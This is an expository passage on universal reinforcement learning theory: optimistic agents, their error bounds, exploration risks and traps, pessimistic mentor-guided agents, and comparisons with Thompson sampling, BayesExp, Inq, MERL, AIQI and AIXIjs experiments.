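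Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 would also give a proper distribution that dominates μ, but it can change the policies' values and so produce a different agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the interpretation of missing probability as death. They argue that treating it as total ignorance about what comes next is equally natural, and they study other ways of computing expected utility on that basis. The repair works for the standard value function, which in effect counts missing probability as zero reward. The choice of zero matters because, as Martin and colleagues show, an agent that knows its environment seeks death if rewards run from −1 to 0.

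### Removing contradicted hypotheses

Domination suits mixtures but not single deterministic environments, because these give probability 0 to every outcome except the one they predict. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter therefore assume instead that the true environment is in a finite set M of deterministic hypotheses. The agent picks the hypothesis with the highest achievable value and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that hypothesis, the agent picks again from those that still fit the history.

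At most |M| − 1 contradictions can occur, where |M| is the number of hypotheses, because the true environment μ is never contradicted. After the last contradiction, the agent follows some hypothesis ν forever. Everything it receives matches ν's predictions, so its true value equals V∗_ν. This is at least V∗_μ, because the agent chose the hypothesis with the highest value and μ was among the candidates. No policy can get more than V∗_μ in μ, so the agent's value is exactly V∗_μ.

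The agent can be optimal without knowing which environment it is in. Suppose action a always gives 1 and action b always gives 0, but under the agent's hypothesis b gives 1/2. The agent takes a forever and never discovers the mistake, but it loses no reward. If the list contains only Orseau's two environments, the agent takes α as soon as doing so would be worthwhile in the second one, and it learns which environment it is in with at most one excursion.

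The argument also requires that ν remain the most optimistic hypothesis for as long as it fits the history. Suppose another hypothesis that also still fits had a higher value at some later step. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards up to that step, so a policy that copied the agent until then and switched afterwards would have had a higher value from the beginning, and the agent would have chosen the other hypothesis. This depends on geometric discounting, under which the agent ranks future rewards the same way at every step.

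### How many errors the agent makes

The same reasoning gives a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's value falls more than ε short of the optimum. In the version from Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 article, it is

(|M| − 1) · (−ln(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ)

For 10 environments, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 414 steps. Rewards more than about 44 steps ahead contribute less than 0.1 in total, so if the agent's hypothesis is not contradicted in the next 44 steps, the agent is within 0.1 of the optimum now. Larger errors can only occur in the 44 steps before a contradiction, and there are at most nine contradictions. The formula uses 46 in place of 44, which gives 9 × 46 = 414. The 2012 paper had |M| in place of |M| − 1, which gives about 461.

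An ε of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum value here. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, the limit rises to about 4,145 steps. The limit restricts how many errors occur but not when, since a hypothesis may fit the history for a very long time before it fails. It also doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses, because an irreversible mistake lowers the best value that later steps are compared with.

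In general, the limit must grow in proportion to the number of environments. If one of ten buttons gives a reward, there are ten hypotheses, and each failed press rules out only one. But many lists of environments have more structure. Sunehag and Hutter treat an observation as a set of features and define a law as a rule that predicts some of them from the history and the action. A set of laws defines an environment if it covers every feature and no two of its laws ever conflict. An observation that contradicts a law then rules out every environment that uses that law.

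Sunehag and Hutter's example has a fixed string of binary features. With 20 features there are 2^20 environments, or about a million, but only 40 laws, one for each possible value of each feature. Any complete environment needs 20 laws, so at most 20 can fail. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit falls from about 48 million steps to about 920.

In this example, the agent sees all 20 features at once, so its first observation identifies the environment and the laws don't help it learn faster. They do improve the guarantee, because they allow contradictions to be counted more efficiently. The improvement is more realistic if the agent has to test 20 switches one at a time, each of which may or may not give a reward. Each failed test then rules out half the remaining environments, and at most 20 tests can fail. If every law describes a whole environment, the laws don't improve the guarantee.

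### Random environments and longer lists

If the hypotheses involve chance, an observation may make one of them very unlikely without contradicting it. The agent then removes a hypothesis when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability assigned by any hypothesis on the list. This rule can eliminate the true environment through bad luck. By an inequality of Joseph Doob's, the chance that a given wrong hypothesis ever assigns the history at least 1/z times the probability that the truth does is at most z. The truth therefore survives with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), and if it does, the agent eventually comes within any ε of the optimum and stays there. The proof can again use an environment like ν̂ because the remaining hypotheses all merge with the truth.

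With 10 hypotheses and z = 0.001, the probability of success is at least 99.1%. A higher z removes wrong hypotheses faster but lowers this bound. If each observation is twice as likely under the truth as under some wrong hypothesis, removing that hypothesis takes 10 observations at z = 0.001. At z = 0.01 it takes 7, but the bound falls to 91%.

Sunehag and Hutter give no error bound for this agent. For a variant that removes hypotheses by comparing predicted and actual rewards, they prove a bound of order |M|/ε², ignoring logarithms, but only for γ = 0. In that case only the next reward counts, so the proof doesn't have to deal with delayed consequences. They conjecture a similar result for larger γ.

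The agent can handle an infinite class of environments if every environment in the class is within a small distance of some member of a finite set. It then uses that set as its hypotheses and accepts a small error. The 2012 paper measures distance by total variation over the whole future, and gives the example of Markov decision processes of a fixed size, where the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. That example doesn't work, because two coins with even slightly different biases can be told apart with certainty by their long-run frequencies, which puts them at the maximum distance of 1. The 2015 article also allows distance to be the largest difference in any policy's value, which avoids the problem.

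For an infinite list of deterministic environments, the agent starts with a few and adds the others gradually. It adds one only when the number of steps at which its current hypotheses have disagreed about the chosen action is below a budget N(t), and it never considers many more than N(t) environments at once. With γ = 0, the number of errors by step t is at most N(t) plus the time it takes to reach the true environment. If N(t) = √t, the agent makes at most 1,000 errors in the first million steps, plus the time it takes to reach the true environment. The share of steps with errors goes to zero, so the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. But if the true environment is the millionth on the list, the agent doesn't consider it until about step 10^12. A faster-growing budget shortens this wait but allows more errors afterwards.

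When environments are random, the agent can also add hypotheses over time from an infinite list, provided that every environment on the list dominates the true environment μ and at least one is optimistic at each history. But the hypotheses may disagree for arbitrarily long after each addition, so Sunehag and Hutter could not show that the share of errors goes to zero.

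## What exploration costs, and how other exploring agents compare

The convergence theorems apply only to the optimistic agent's performance from its current history onward, so they put no limit on what it may lose while exploring. In an example from Sunehag and Hutter, an agent that destroys itself counts as optimal from then on.

They also use an older example of Hutter's, in which one action leads to heaven, a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to hell, a reward of 0 at every step forever. The agent doesn't know which is which. An optimistic agent whose hypotheses include both possibilities gives both actions the same high value, so it chooses by its tie-breaking rule. If it chooses wrongly and γ = 0.9, it loses a value of 10, but this counts as a single error, at the step where it chose. No agent can avoid the risk, because nothing it sees before choosing distinguishes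 the two environments.

The guarantees mean more if the best achievable value is the same after every history, because an agent that does as well as it can from its current position then also does as well as it could have from the start.

Optimism can also lead an agent to take avoidable risks. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and a risky action permanently fixes the reward at either 1 or 0. AIXI takes the risk only if it assigns the good outcome a probability above 90%. An optimistic agent with several priors takes it if any of them makes the good outcome that likely. An optimistic agent with a set of hypotheses instead takes it as long as a remaining hypothesis predicts the good outcome. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that optimistic agents investigate whether a policy is as good as it might be, but not whether it is bad or very bad.

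They suggest having a pessimist first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment on the list. The optimist would then choose among the rest. In the example above, the agent would take the safe 0.9. But the pessimist may rule out the best action, and the error bounds then apply only to the remaining actions. In the heaven-and-hell example, the pessimist rules out both actions, so the agent has to reconsider both. If the list contained all computable environments, the pessimist would rule out every action, because for any action there is a computable environment that punishes it forever.

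### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues showed in 2020 that agents with the strongest guarantees face a more general danger. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their terminology, incapacitated.

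An event remains accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a computable policy could cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability. The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum, because an agent that already receives nearly the highest possible reward forever would have no reason to try anything else.

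The proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it stopped trying some sequence of actions in a situation that keeps recurring. Some computable environment matches the true one up to that point, but in it one more try brings a reward of 1 forever. To be optimal there, the agent must try again. It sees the same history in the true environment, so it tries again there too, and the same reasoning applies after every failure. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

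For a weakly optimal agent, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or the opportunities to cause it stop making up a fixed share of the agent's time. Neither version gives a time limit, so the agent might last a very long time. "Incapacitated" may also be too strong a word because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, an event can become inaccessible without harming the agent. They use it because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer destroy itself.

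The theorem does not apply to the optimistic agent, which lacks the required guarantee over all computable environments. With a finite set of universal priors, the agent isn't even weakly optimal over that class, because Orseau's argument against AIXI applies to each prior. The agent may therefore stop exploring before it has tried everything dangerous, but it could still destroy itself in a single gamble that looks better under one of its priors than it is.

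Cohen and colleagues also consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable in light of their result. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test it by jumping.

### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a pessimistic agent that was directly inspired by the optimistic one and designed to avoid novelty. The pessimistic agent ranks environments by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then picks the policy whose lowest value across those environments is highest.

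In the example with the safe 0.9, suppose each agent assigns 97% probability to the risky action's good outcome. AIXI would take the risk. So would a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95, because the good outcome alone covers more than 95% of its belief. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic agent also has to consider the bad outcome, so it chooses the safe action.

A pessimistic agent explores little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can act on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that environment. It asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0.

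If the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and every reward the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum, then with probability 1 the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any margin, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

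Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E that a computer can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w_μ)

Here w_μ is the starting weight of the true environment. The constant c is the relative weight of a punishing environment, which is identical to μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, both environments predict the same observations, so their relative weight stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the punishing environment, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The dogmatic prior used a similar environment to trap AIXI in a bad policy, but here it protects against disasters that the designers never described.

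If w_μ is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10^−11 of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent learns more about μ before it takes over. If this raised the weight of μ to 1/2 with c unchanged, β would only have to be within 5 in a million of 1. The guarantee doesn't cover disasters caused by the mentor, and the method discourages unprecedented good events as much as bad ones. There is also no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

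Cohen and colleagues proposed a less cautious agent, Mentee, which also leaves exploration to a mentor but otherwise maximises expected value as AIXI does. It has the same two guarantees about performance and requests for help, but it can still destroy itself by acting on a false belief while exploiting.

Wyeth and Hutter connect AIXI itself to pessimism through the probability that a universal prior leaves unassigned when programs stop producing output. If this missing probability represents ignorance, it could belong to any continuation of the history, so the prior stands for a set of probability distributions. They calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which handles probabilities that don't add up in the usual way. Here the integral equals the lowest expected utility over the set. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives no reward, so this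 lowest expected utility is AIXI's usual value.

Interpreting the end of an interaction as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices if 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step k has weight 2^−k. If the end means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, less than the 1 from always taking action 1. If it means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, a pessimist assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the end. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so even the pessimist prefers it. An optimist would assume rewards of 2 instead and value action 2 at 2.

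Wyeth and Hutter say that treating missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. But an agent that was optimistic about it would, oddly, value the point at which its hypotheses stop making predictions as highly as heaven.

### Other rules for exploring

Several other agents keep exploring in general environments. They differ in what makes them explore and in what their designers can prove:

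| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic agent | Acts on the prior or hypothesis with the highest value | Strongly optimal where its optimism condition holds |
| Thompson sampling | Acts for a while on one hypothesis, chosen at random by probability | Optimal in mean over any countable class |
| BayesExp | Seeks information in bursts | Weakly optimal over all computable environments |
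| Inq | Seeks information with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn | Strongly optimal over all computable environments, if its horizon is bounded |
| MERL | Tests the policy on whose value its hypotheses disagree most | Limited number of errors, with high probability, over a finite class |
| AIQI | Takes random actions at a fixed rate | Eventually within ε of optimal, if its predictor includes the truth |

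A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. An optimistic agent immediately acts on a very rewarding hypothesis on its list, even if that hypothesis is unlikely. A Thompson sampling agent that gives the same hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000 acts on it in about one period in 1,000, or about once every 44,000 steps if each period lasts 44 steps.

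Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected gap between the Thompson sampling agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero. This property, called optimality in mean, allows large gaps to recur forever. For example, if a gap of 1 occurred independently with probability 1/t at each step t, the expected gap would go to zero, but there would be about 14 gaps on average in the first million steps, and more would always follow.

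They also proved a result about regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the beginning. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret includes the reward lost by falling into a trap. The agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, but only if we assume it can recover from its mistakes.

BayesExp behaves like AIXI until the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold. It then ignores reward for one effective horizon and follows the policy it expects to learn the most from. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, defines information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so an agent that learns which of two equally likely environments is the true one gains one bit. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring while there is something left to learn.

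The bursts become rarer because an agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn. If the entropy is 20 bits, the agent can expect at most 200 bursts in which it gains 0.1 bits each. Inq, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies on the same fact. It considers exploring for many lengths of time and explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain from each. This makes Inq strongly optimal, which BayesExp is not.

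Random exploration at a falling rate would be simpler, but it can miss rare opportunities. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and an action reveals something useful only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its whole life, the agent explores at those steps 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time on average. An agent guided by information gain instead explores more when it expects to learn something.

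MERL, which Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag introduced in 2013, looks for a policy whose value differs most between the hypotheses that are still plausible, then follows it to find out which of them are wrong. Like BayesExp, it has periods in which it chooses actions to gain information rather than reward.

### The dispute over pure exploration

Sunehag and Hutter call agents with explicit phases of pure exploration irrational. Their example has three options, which return between 0 and 0.3, between 0.7 and 0.8, and between 0.2 and 0.85. The optimist takes the third. If only the first two are available, an agent that tests whatever it is most uncertain about takes the first.

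The third option also has the widest range, so an agent that explores for its own sake would test it first too. But once that agent knows what the third option returns, it goes on to the option that returns at most 0.3, which the optimist never takes.

The criticism is right if each range covers everything that could follow from the choice, including any benefit from what the agent learns. Nothing the agent discovers could then make the first option worthwhile, so MERL and BayesExp can waste time testing it. If the ranges cover only the immediate return, a poor option may still be worth testing because of what the agent could learn from it about better ones.

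An agent that considers all computable environments never has such ranges, because it can't rule out that an option will eventually lead to heaven. To be strongly optimal over that class, it has to keep testing options that look hopeless. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether strong optimality over all computable environments is worth having. The optimistic agent avoids many pointless tests, but its guarantee depends on a condition it cannot check.

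Pure exploration is hardest to defend when there are traps. During a burst of exploration, BayesExp doesn't weigh the reward it may lose, so it may enter a trap because it is unsure what is there. The optimistic agent wouldn't enter for that reason alone, but it would if one of its hypotheses predicted enough reward. It considers the best case, however bad the worst case is, so it avoids only some of the recklessness that Sunehag and Hutter criticise in other agents.

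### Random actions at a fixed rate

AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, comes from the February 2026 paper *A Model-Free Universal AI*. It has no model of its environment. It predicts how much reward it will receive over a fixed number of future steps after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. At a small, fixed rate, it takes a random action instead.

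The paper proves that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best achievable value, with probability 1. The proof assumes that the agent's predictor includes the true probabilities of its future rewards. This assumption is hard to satisfy because those probabilities depend on the agent's future behavior, which depends on the predictor. One known solution uses a theoretical device called a reflective oracle. For ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem allows at most one random choice per 1,000 steps on average and requires predictions about 66 steps ahead.

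AIQI learns only about its own policy. If another policy generates the history, AIQI may fail to find the best policy in cases where AIXI would succeed. Its random actions also never become rarer. If one of two available actions is always fatal, an agent that makes one random choice per 1,000 steps survives for about 2,000 steps on average, even if it already knows which action is fatal. The paper leaves more sophisticated exploration, such as seeking information, to future work.

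### What the simulations tested

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports experiments with AIXIjs, a program that simulates approximations of AIXI and its variants. The paper lists optimism among the proposed variants but includes no experiments with an optimistic agent, and Aslanides had not included one in the original software. The planning method that the agents share favours rarely tried actions, but only when choosing which possible futures to simulate, and it doesn't make the agent act on its most optimistic hypothesis.

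The main experiments used a 10 × 10 maze with a dispenser that gave 100 points 75% of the time. The agents planned only six steps ahead, and each result is an average over 50 runs. The approximation of AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze, it stayed with a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

Thompson sampling still did worse than AIXI, despite its stronger guarantee. In Aslanides's thesis, none of its 50 runs found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. The agent often picked a hypothesis that put the dispenser more than six steps away, beyond its planning horizon. It also tended to go to a single square and wait there, while AIXI kept moving through unexplored parts of the maze. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents the same computing time and let them plan ten steps ahead. These results have little bearing on the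 theorems, which concern unlimited planning and the distant future, but they show that a better guarantee doesn't ensure better early performance.

Other agents in the experiments sought only knowledge. Those that looked for improbable observations got stuck at a source of random noise, because they could never reliably predict what it would produce. An agent that sought information gain ignored the noise and had explored more than 90% of its maze by step 440.

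Cohen and colleagues later used the same software to test Mentee in mazes with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and did better than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues did not test an optimistic agent either.
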